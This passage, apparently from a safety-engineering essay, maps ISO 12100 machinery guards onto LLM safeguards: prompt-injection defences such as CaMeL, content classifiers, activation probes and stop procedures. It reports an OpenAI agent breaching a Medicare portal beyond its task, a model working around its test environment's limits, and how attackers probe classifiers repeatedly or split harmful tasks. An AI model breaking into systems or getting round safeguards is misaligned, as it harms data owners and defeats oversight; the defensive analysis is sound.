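so halving its speed leaves a quarter of the energy, whether a fault or a careless operator sets the part moving. The draft also lists limiting radiation to the lowest level at which the machine still works properly. Software engineers call the same idea least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires.

### Limits for an agent

The simplest limit is to leave out a tool. An agent without a payment tool can't pay anyone, unless its other tools can do the same job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a file assistant with only two ordinary commands, for finding and moving files. Hidden instructions could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A command line is riskier because it can replace almost any tool the designer has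 removed.

Read-only access protects records from changes and deletion but does not prevent leaks. Cutting off the network closes the most obvious route for a leak, but it also stops the agent from looking anything up online.

A spending cap limits the severity of harm. An agent that buys office supplies with a prepaid card can lose no more than the balance. If the card refills, the limit becomes

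greatest loss = cap per period × number of periods before someone notices

A cap of €50 a day that nobody checks for 30 days therefore allows a loss of €1,500.

Making actions reversible improves the chance of limiting harm after something goes wrong. For example, an agent can move files to a bin that keeps them for a month instead of erasing them immediately. This doesn't work for secrets, because an agent can't undo the disclosure of a password.

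The designer can also let the model choose only from a fixed set of answers or actions. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings, but not write its own replies. Customers with a problem that nobody anticipated then get no useful answer.

Where the designer puts a limit determines which step of the hierarchy it belongs to. A prepaid card passes the safeguards-off test because there is nothing to switch off. A program that blocks payments above €50 is a protective device. A standing instruction to spend less than €50 leaves the agent able to spend more. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 covers control systems under inherently safe design, but the second draft would move those requirements to safeguarding, which fits this distinction.

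### An e-mail assistant, permission by permission

An assistant that can read a user's whole mailbox, draft replies and send them is exposed to prompt injection, in which a stranger's e-mail contains hidden instructions. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as a single stream of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that there is no reliable way to make a model follow the user's instructions and ignore the stranger's.

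The assistant can leak private mail this way only if it can read the mail, read the stranger's text and send something out. The builder can remove these abilities one at a time.

| Change | Harm it rules out | Use it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sending, so that the user sends each draft | The assistant e-mails people on its own in the user's name | Replies while the user is away |
| Remove web access, and show drafts and summaries without live links or remote images | Private text leaves as part of a web address | Opening linked documents or checking a train time |
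| Let the assistant read only the conversation the user has open | A stranger's message draws in mail from other conversations | Questions such as "Where are we with the Leeds project?" |
| Replace free drafts with ten stock replies | A draft contains false facts or hidden data | Personal replies |
| Remove reading, so that the user types in the facts | Instructions in incoming mail reach the assistant directly | Summaries and search |

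Many builders could reasonably stop after the third change, because the assistant can then draw only on the open conversation, most of which the recipient has usually seen already. The user might still send a draft that a stranger's message has altered, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user can miss data hidden in characters that don't display. But the last two changes would make the assistant much less useful, and few people would want one that can't read their e-mail.

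An assessor should check these limits in the mail server's permissions, because removing the send button from the screen does not remove the hazard if the assistant's account can still send mail.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Removing the send command makes the assistant much less useful to someone who wants it to work while they are in meetings. CaMeL keeps the command but prevents a stranger's text from controlling when the assistant uses it. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the system in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They built on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, a privileged one that plans and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text and has no tools.

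Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the e-mail.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the e-mail, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
3. A piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. It gives the e-mail to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an e-mail address.
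4. The interpreter stores the address as a variable. The privileged model sees neither the e-mail nor the address.
5. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Since the address came from an e-mail, it counts as untrusted too.
6. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

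Suppose the e-mail also contains an order to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The order may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the program has no forwarding step. The e-mail can't add one, because the privileged model wrote the program before the system opened the e-mail.

The stranger can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address for Bob, so CaMeL also needs labels and policies. Under the safeguards-off test, separating the two models is a design measure and the policy check is a safeguard.

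### What the separation costs

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging, and 35 attacker goals. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" it, but later tests found that CaMeL's security policies also block many legitimate tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With its policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 37.5 percent of the runs, about half as many as with the policies off. Some of the tasks tell the agent to pay whatever a file specifies, and a policy that treats files as untrusted must block those payments.

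With the policies off, a few attacks succeeded. In two runs, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the attacker's file could choose any tool. The protection that separation provides therefore depends on the program the privileged model writes.

Planning before seeing any data can also leave tasks unfinished. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, where one agent delegates work to four others. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the program was already fixed when a result showed that the task needed another step.

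The two groups used different tasks and models, so their figures can't be added together. Better models will probably lose less performance when planning blind, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

It is unclear whether the best models still need this protection. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without CaMeL. They caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and point to a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model. For an agent that can move money, a structural limit is better assurance than a good test score.

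### Simpler patterns and newer designs

Many products don't need the full CaMeL design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trick a user into entering a request for the wrong listed action |
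| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted text only by reference, and a model without tools reads it | Change what the second model returns |
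| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's wording before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

They expect a fixed plan to make an e-mail assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on incoming mail. But they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while those agents depend on the current kind of language model.

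Several designs from 2026 address CaMeL's weaknesses. Garby and colleagues found a gap in its labels. If a secret determines whether a program changes a variable, leaving the variable unchanged reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL still labels the variable public. Their own system closes this gap, with computer-checked proofs, and lets a program mark untrusted data as trusted in an explicit step that an auditor can find. It completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and only two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Labels record where data came from, which doesn't help if the user has already decided to trust the file.

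Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap in systems where several agents work together. One agent can copy untrusted text into its request to a second agent, which then treats the text as an instruction. Their remedy sends instructions and data separately. In their tests, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used it alone, and none with the remedy.

Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen are harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for the screens the agent might encounter. Their system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to the plan but could influence which of the planned steps the agent took, for instance with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice.

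*Twin Agent* (2026) moves away from planning everything first. One agent explores untrusted material but cannot take privileged actions, and the system restricts what that agent can pass on. *SecureClaw* (2026) replaces private text inside the system with reference numbers, and a separate component carries out only actions tied to a specific request.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There was no sign that an outsider had planted instructions. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) adds that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and that it had already tried and failed to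 get non-public data from another Australian health body. The agent retrieved public and non-public files from the portal and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted any data.

The harm was small largely because the portal held non-sensitive information. The same behaviour towards a server holding patient records could have been disastrous. Read-only access would not have prevented most of the harm, which consisted of unauthorised reading. A rule that allowed only government websites would also have failed, because the portal was one. Giving the agent a downloaded copy of the published figures and no network connection would have ruled out the breach, but the agent could then have used only the tables that someone had chosen to download.

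CaMeL offers little protection here, because it defends a trusted planner against other people's text, and the problem was the agent's own choice of methods.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August and notified the Australian agency on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. A limit on what the agent could reach would have worked from the start, whether or not anyone was monitoring it.

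### Less reach, less general

Least privilege requires the designer to know the task, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents, unlike traditional programs, do not compute fixed tasks. Each permission the designer removes brings the product closer to the narrow, declared uses for which ISO 12100 works well, but makes it less like the general assistant that people wanted.

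A partial remedy is to grant permissions for each request instead of for the whole product. A request to book a train would give the assistant access to the booking tool but not the mailbox. The assistant could still handle many kinds of request, with limited access during each one. But an agent may turn out to need another tool halfway through a task, which is also how many of CaMeL's plans fail. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and Willison, who has worked with application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies himself.

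Removing permissions also does not prevent the harm that people do with an assistant's words. When a parent follows an assistant's answer and gives a child the wrong dose, or a fraudster copies a letter it wrote into his own e-mail program, the user takes the harmful action, so the designer has no permission to remove. An open chat assistant cannot be limited to prewritten answers, so its designer must address these hazards in the second step.

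## Step two: classifiers and stop functions as safeguards

The designer of a paper-cutting guillotine faces much the same difficulty as the maker of an open chat assistant. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, uses the guillotine as a worked example. A weaker knife would not cut, and the operator has to line up the paper where the knife comes down, so the designer can neither remove the hazard nor keep people away from it. Instead, the designer covers all other openings to the danger zone and adds devices that control when the knife may fall. The operator's hands must be outside the danger zone during the cut, a light curtain interrupts the cut if someone else reaches in, and the machine stops automatically after the cut.

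An assistant that can state lethal doses and write letters in a bank's name still has hazards, so its designer needs equivalents of the safeguards used on machinery.

### Machine safeguards and their counterparts

The descriptions of machine safeguards in this table follow the second draft of ISO 12100.

| Machine safeguard | What it does | Nearest counterpart | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
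| Fixed guard, such as a screwed-on cover | Blocks the way to the hazard until someone removes it with tools | Input classifier, which checks each request before the model answers | Partial: users of a hosted model can't remove it, but it blocks only what it recognises |
| Interlocking guard | Keeps a hazardous function from starting until the guard closes, and stops it if the guard opens | Human approval before an agent's action | Close in mechanism, but a person can approve a harmful action |
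| Presence sensor, such as a light curtain | Stops the machine when it detects a person | Output classifier, or a check on the model's internal activations, which stops an answer partway | Close in timing, loose in what it detects |
| Limiting device | Keeps speed, pressure or load within a set limit | Cap on an agent's payments | Very close, because ordinary software compares two numbers |
| Limiting device | As above | Account monitoring, which restricts a user after repeated warnings | Loose: it usually reacts after the user has already received some answers |

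When an action such as a payment requires human approval, the software holds it until someone clicks to release it. Unlike an interlock switch, which detects whether the guard is shut, the click doesn't confirm that anyone checked the action, because people in a hurry approve things without reading them. For a payment, the approval screen should therefore show the real recipient and amount, taken from the command itself and not from the model's description of it.

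The second draft also requires guards and protective devices to be robust, be hard to bypass and create no new hazards. They must interfere with the work as little as possible, because interference gives people a reason to defeat them. For a classifier, interference means refusing harmless requests. A pharmacist whose questions about overdoses are repeatedly refused will probably switch to another product, which may have weaker protection.

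AI developers depend heavily on this second step. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, reports that developers rely more on measures taken after release than on experimental ways of removing knowledge, such as unlearning, because they can implement and assess these later measures more reliably. That is a fair reason to move on from unlearning to safeguards, but not to skip training-data filtering, which the Forum recommends combining with other measures.

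### How a content classifier works

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

1. Staff write rules in plain language that list permitted and restricted subjects. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict the purification of controlled chemicals.
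2. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers on both sides of the line.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples, and a model writes simulated attacks. The team adds harmless conversations collected from contractors.
4. The team trains one language model to score requests and another to score answers.
5. The team sets a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a request or an answer.

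The list of permitted subjects matters as much as the list of restricted ones, because without it the classifier tends to block anything that mentions chemistry. Written rules also make the safeguard easier to update, because staff can respond to a new hazard by changing the rules and generating new examples, without retraining the assistant.

The input classifier reads the request before the model starts to answer. The output classifier works while the model is writing, because users see the answer as it appears and the system can't take back what they have already read. It produces a new score after every token, and the system stops the answer at the first token k for which

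p(harmful | first k tokens) > θ

where θ is the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also stops more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the one that blocked the most attacks within fixed limits on false refusals, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a set of real multi-turn conversations.

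Stopping a model's output takes time. During one test, a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A machine designer mounts a light curtain far enough from a knife that the knife stops before a hand can reach it. A chat system's designer can get a similar margin by holding back a short stretch of text until the classifier has scored it. An assessor should test the complete product for this delay, since tests of the classifier alone would not reveal it.

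### What the tests of Anthropic's classifiers found

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a universal method, a single approach that gets detailed answers to most questions in a restricted field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

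The team then built a more usable version for chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked more than 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for the same model relying only on its trained refusals. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7 percent. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier system, not on this one with the low refusal rate.

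In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model in an eight-level challenge. The Decoder (2025) reported that one participant had passed all eight levels within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages in total. According to an unofficial summary page, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, four of 339 participants had passed all eight by the end, one of them with a universal method.

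This generation of classifiers did worse in later paid testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as a high-risk weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts, and four of them worked on all eight questions.

The 2026 successor checks traffic in two stages. The first is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model reads the answer together with the request, and the system combines the two scores:

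final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The first stage can have many false alarms because it only sends conversations for a closer look. In a month-long trial on real traffic, in which the system's decisions did not affect users, the first stage passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic and the system would have refused 0.05 percent. The system needed only 3.5 percent of the computing that the older classifiers used. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but in their own side-by-side test the older generation refused 0.073 percent. The saving in computing is therefore much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

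Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the successor and found one high-risk weakness, but no method that worked on all eight questions. This is encouraging but thin evidence that the successor is stronger. At the older generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 weaknesses on average, and if the attempts were independent, there would have been about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal methods against an intermediate version that had two stages but no probe.

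### Checks on internal activations

Probes need little extra computation because they read numbers the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion. The probe alone was nearly as good as the larger of their two separate classifiers at stopping recorded attacks. The probe and that classifier made different mistakes, so they worked better together than either did alone.

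Probes can also detect misuse of an agent partway through a long task. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation. They divided recorded agent sessions into chunks, such as a single request or action, and had a language model label each one as harmful or safe. With its alarm level set to flag at most 5 percent of a set of difficult but harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful chunks. A separate language model that read the text caught 72.7 percent. With an extra processor to run it, the probe reduced the system's output speed by 0.6 percent.

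The 93.1 percent excludes chunks that the labelling model could not classify with confidence. In computer security, these uncertain cases are often the important ones, because defenders and attackers do much the same work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also warns that probes are fragile when real use differs from the training data. In that study, probes trained on short conversations failed on long ones.

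The designer must also decide what happens if the safeguard fails. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes that can stop an answer midway. Its operator can choose whether a failed probe lets the answer continue (failing open) or stops it (failing closed). The second draft of ISO 12100 requires that the failure of a component in an interlocking guard stop the hazardous function or prevent it from starting, which is the equivalent of failing closed. A maker that chooses to fail open, perhaps to keep its service running during a fault, should record which hazards are then unguarded and for how long.

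### Failures per hour and misses per request

A machine designer can buy a light curtain with a stated reliability. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the parts of control systems that perform safety functions, defines five performance levels. The 2023 edition expresses reliability as the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. IFA lists the range for each level, based on the 2015 edition.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
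|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

The level a safety function needs depends on the severity of the injury, the time people spend in danger and their chance of escape. The guillotine scores worst on all three, so its light curtain and other safety functions need level e. Engineers calculate the level achieved from the reliability of the components, any duplicate channels and the share of faults that automatic tests detect. The result is an estimate, and different methods can give different values, according to a technical report that ISO published in March 2026.

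A dangerous failure means that the device has stopped protecting people, for instance because a relay has stuck. When a classifier misses a harmful request, the program has run as built but given the wrong result. Machinery engineers would call this a systematic failure, which they can remove only by changing the device's design, manufacture or use. IFA explains that ISO 13849-1 requires measures against such failures but assesses them only qualitatively, and that a low probability of failure is worthless if the designer has overlooked something fundamental. The second draft of ISO 12100 is more directly relevant to classifiers because it lists an unacceptable rate of false negatives, or misses, among the ways AI can cause hazardous machine behaviour, though it gives no figure for what is unacceptable.

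A classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. To turn it into misses per hour, an assessor needs two more numbers:

misses per hour = requests per hour × share that are harmful × miss rate

Suppose two services use the same classifier, which has a 5 percent miss rate. The traffic figures are invented, though the larger is close to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day.

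| | Small company tool | Public assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Share that are harmful | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harmful requests per hour | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Misses per hour | 0.0005, or one in 83 days | 50 |

The same classifier misses 100,000 times as many harmful requests on the public assistant as on the small tool. To keep misses below 10⁻⁷ an hour, the upper limit of level e, it would have to miss fewer than one in 10 billion harmful requests on the public assistant, and fewer than one in 100,000 on the small tool. No practical test could confirm the rate for the public assistant, because testers would need far more than 10 billion harmful requests.

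The miss rate also depends on the kind of request. Suppose the classifier misses 1 percent of plainly worded harmful requests and 41 percent of disguised ones. If one harmful request in ten is disguised, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

If half of the harmful requests are disguised, the share that the same classifier misses rises to 21 percent. A maker that reports only "95 percent blocked" therefore omits most of what an assessor needs, including the mix of requests in the test and how that mix compares with real traffic.

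Even a correct figure for misses per hour would not be a performance level, because a miss is a wrong decision about text and may hurt nobody. Machinery engineers also choose their measure according to how often a safeguard has to act. ANSI's *ISO 13849-1:2023* says the standard covers safety functions in frequent or continuous demand and excludes those in low demand. For low-demand functions, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, engineers usually state a probability of failure on demand. This is the closest established measure to a miss rate, but it holds only if the demands resemble those the engineers designed for.

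### Stopping, suspending and withdrawing

Guards sometimes fail, so ISO 12100 includes complementary measures that support the three steps. The best known is the emergency stop, which a person must be able to trigger with a single action. Under the second draft, it must be easy to find and reach, and must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating further hazards. Resetting the button must not restart the machine.

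All of this applies to an agent too. The stop button must make the surrounding software cut off the agent's access to its tools, because a typed request to stop is only more text for the model to process. After a reset, the agent should wait for a person to start it again. Stopping can also do damage, for instance if the agent has deleted the old copies of some files but not yet saved the new ones. Similarly, the guillotine's knife or clamping bar could stop on someone's hand, so springs pull both back up. An agent's designer can have the software either complete all the changes in a linked group or undo them all.

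A machine may still hold energy after someone cuts the power, for example in a raised load or a pressurised hose. The second draft therefore requires a way to disconnect the supply, lock it off, release or restrain the stored energy, and confirm that these steps worked. For an agent, the equivalents of stored energy are scheduled e-mails, background programs and passwords that still work. A complete stop procedure cancels the e-mails, stops the programs, revokes the passwords and checks the result in the logs of the systems that the agent could reach.

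The draft requires a machine under wireless remote control to stop automatically when it no longer receives correct signals. An agent could likewise pause when it loses contact with its supervising software or when nobody has responded for a set time. Such pauses suit an agent that changes customer records better than one that sorts photographs overnight.

Suspending an account stops one user without interrupting service for others. It works better than a single refusal against someone who keeps trying, but a single flag is poor evidence against anyone. Suppose the classifier on the public assistant also flags 0.05 percent of harmless requests. It would then raise 50,000 false alarms an hour and only 950 correct ones, so fewer than one flag in 50 would point to a harmful request. Waiting for several flags helps, but less than it would if false alarms were independent, because some harmless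 users trigger them repeatedly. A toxicologist, for example, may trigger one every working day. A person should therefore review the conversations before a long suspension, and the user should have a way to appeal. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes interventions that are proportionate to the concern.

If the problem affects every user, a maker can withdraw a model version from its own servers and switch everyone back to an earlier one. Switching back also changes the product. The second draft requires manufacturers to validate remote software updates that could affect safety and to inform the people affected beforehand, which is sensible for model versions too. For example, if the model maker withdraws the version behind the pharmacy tool overnight, the tool's builder needs a fallback it has already tested, or the tool should stop working until the tests are complete.

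In most cases a model's maker decides whether to withdraw it. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for governments to have that power, so that releases that fail high safety standards can be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

Reporting an incident lets other people protect themselves and gives designers evidence for their next risk assessment, though it does not stop anything itself. In a policy proposal published the same month, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers to disclose incidents on an ongoing basis. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* gives the proposed deadline for serious security incidents as 15 days. By comparison, OpenAI notified the Australian agency at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach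 internally.

The second draft of ISO 12100 includes near misses, incidents that hurt nobody, in the history a designer should consult. For a language model, these include harmful answers that a classifier stopped only near the end and payments that a person rejected at the approval screen. A maker that records only actual harm would lose this evidence, which may be the earliest sign that a safeguard is weakening.

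## Where the comparison with a machine guard fails

Machine guards carry over well to language models when the hazard can be measured outside the model. A spending cap, for example, works on an agent much as a load limiter works on a crane. Most conversations with an open chat assistant contain nothing comparable to measure, and they also lack several other conditions that machine guards depend on.

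### Hazards that show in a measurement

The York group's drone has a guard of this kind. Limits on its commands keep it from stalling, whatever the learned controller puts out. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. For a drone with fixed wings in a level turn, the stalling speed rises with the angle of bank, φ:

stalling speed in the turn = stalling speed in level flight ÷ √(cos φ)

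Suppose a drone stalls at 12 metres per second in level flight and is flying at 15. To avoid a stall, the software must keep the bank below about 50 degrees. The software needs only an airspeed sensor and a short calculation for this, and an engineer can check both without studying the controller.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, a more elaborate guard for robots that take orders in ordinary language. SafeGate uses ISO 12100's account of how a hazard leads to harm.

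1. A language model reads the command, a description of the scene and whatever the system holds about the user. It lists possible hazards and missing information.
2. The software matches each hazard to a template that people have written, which sets out the conditions for preventing it.
3. Fixed rules reject the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. They refer it to a person if a template or critical information is missing, and otherwise authorise it.
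4. While the robot works, a monitor checks the conditions before and after each action. It halts the robot at the first violation, and the planning software cannot override the halt.

In a synthetic benchmark, SafeGate let through none of 100 unsafe tasks and 77 of 83 safe ones. Two systems that checked commands against constraints let through 26 and 39 of the unsafe tasks. SafeGate's true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, because the benchmark included only 100 unsafe tasks.

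SafeGate's weak point is its first step, which still relies on a language model to identify hazards. The fixed rules act only on the hazards the model lists, so they authorise the task if the list is empty. The monitor in the last step is more like the drone's limiter, since it checks the state of the robot and the room.

In York's other example, the treatment of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a wrong decision harms the patient before anyone can detect it. A guard could block a dose ten times the usual one, but a dose within the normal range can still be wrong for a particular patient. University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?* points out that doctors have yet to define the best treatment, so a guard has no agreed standard to check against. Safety therefore depends more on the model itself, whose design is the subject of *Safety-Driven Design of Machine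 Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021).

Many hazards of a language model are closer to the sepsis case than to the drone. The chat assistant receives no information about whether the parent gave the child the suggested dose. Software can record an agent's actions, but OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an agent may have completed an action before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. The second draft of ISO 12100 lists an excessive or erratic stopping time among the machine features that can rule out relying on a presence sensor alone.

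### No hazard zone to enclose

The Standards Malaysia edition of ISO 12100 defines a hazard zone as any space in or around a machine where a person can be exposed to a hazard. A guard keeps people out of that space. Text has no such zone, because the same words can be safe or harmful depending on who reads them and why. A warning never to mix bleach with an acid cleaner, because the mixture gives off poisonous gas, protects someone cleaning a bathroom but gives the same information to someone who wants to hurt a flatmate.

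A classifier that sees only the words has to treat both readers alike. Suppose a share q of the people who send a certain request mean harm. An answer lets each of them do harm H, and a refusal costs each of the others a benefit B. Refusing everyone is then the better choice if

q × H > (1 − q) × B

If helping a malicious sender does 1,000 times as much harm as helping an honest one does good, refusing makes sense once more than about one sender in 1,000 means harm. Answering the bleach question adds very little harm because the same warning is on the bottle, so the assistant should answer it. For many requests in between, any threshold either turns away honest people or helps a few dangerous ones. A more accurate classifier can't solve this, because the text doesn't show who means harm.

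The designer can get some of that information from the account. Toxicology questions from a poisons centre have a much lower q than anonymous ones, so the threshold can differ. On a few subjects, such as making nerve agents, so few people have an honest need for details that a classifier can treat the whole subject as a hazard zone. Neither approach helps much with business letters, or with health questions from the general public, where the user's motive is as hard to judge as it was when drawing the good-faith boundary.

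Some machines have a milder form of this problem. The second draft of ISO 12100 also warns against relying only on a presence sensor if a machine tends to eject material, since a flying piece of wood can hit someone well away from the blade. But the wood lands within a few metres and a screen can stop it, whereas a chatbot's answer can be copied, forwarded and used a year later in another country.

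### Harmless answers that add up

ISO 12100 requires designers to consider accumulated exposure and combinations of hazards. Noise is the easiest case because a meter can measure the total exposure. Under the usual equal-energy rule, four hours at 88 decibels count as much as eight hours at 85, so an employer can calculate the dose for a whole shift even if no single hour was too loud.

Requests to a language model can't be measured in a common unit and added up. A man looking for his former partner might ask which district a photo shows, when the local gym opens and which buses stop there. Thousands of people ask such questions every day, and each answer is harmless by itself. The answers help him find her only when combined, so a classifier that checks them one at a time will pass them all.

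A guard can assess a task split across several requests only if it can link those requests. That ability depends on ordinary technical details, as OpenAI's monitoring of agents shows. According to OpenAI, the system can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer's software preserves the context in certain ways. For other requests through the same interface, it can send alerts but can't stop the conversation, and it doesn't cover a second interface, Chat Completions. OpenAI built this system to catch agents that act against people's intentions, but a guard against human misuse would face the same difficulty in linking requests.

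Developers can respond by checking longer stretches of activity. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that OpenAI paused deployment of a model that had worked around the limits of its test environment, then developed "trajectory-level" monitoring, which evaluates a sequence of actions together rather than checking whether each one is allowed. This approach could catch the man's three questions if he asked them in one conversation, but probably not if he divided them among three companies' assistants, because each company would see only its own share. Checking months of a user's history would also require keeping a great deal of private data about people who have done nothing wrong.

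A person who has to divide a difficult task into harmless parts and then combine the answers must already understand the task fairly well. This gives some protection, because the model adds less to what that person could do anyway. The argument is fairly strong for making a weapon, which takes expert knowledge to plan, but weak for finding out which gym someone goes to.

### People who search for gaps

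If a light curtain misses one hand in a hundred, the misses fall more or less at random, because operators aren't looking for the places where it fails. An operator who narrowly escapes injury also normally doesn't reach in again. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a language model keeps trying, changing the request each time to find one that works.

Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

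1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 200 attempts, this comes to about 87 percent. The table shows how much a better catch rate helps.

| Share of harmful requests caught | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| 99% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 18% |
| 99.99% | 2% |

Real attempts are not independent, which can help or hurt the designer. If harmful requests come in 100 equally common kinds, and the classifier always catches 99 of them and always misses the other, its catch rate is still 99 percent. Someone who sends the same kind of request 200 times will either always fail or always succeed, but someone who tries each kind in turn is certain to get through within 100 attempts. That person can then repeat the success or tell others about it, whereas a random failure of a light curtain gives people no method to share.

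Limits on attempts help a good deal. If the service suspends an account after ten attempts, the chance of success in the first calculation drops from 87 percent to just under 10 percent, although using 20 accounts brings it back to 87 percent. A maker can also keep looking for gaps itself. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (requests that get past a model's protections) from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. Retesting closes known gaps, while the automated attacks may find some of the others before an attacker does.

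The 87 percent figure is also too high for the best classifiers, at least when only full success counts. In Anthropic's paid tests of its earlier generation, people needed about 53,000 attempts for each serious weakness they found. At that rate, 200 attempts would have about a 0.4 percent chance of finding one. A designer still cannot just enter this figure in a risk assessment, because it depends on how skilled and patient those testers were.

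### Incentives to defeat a guard

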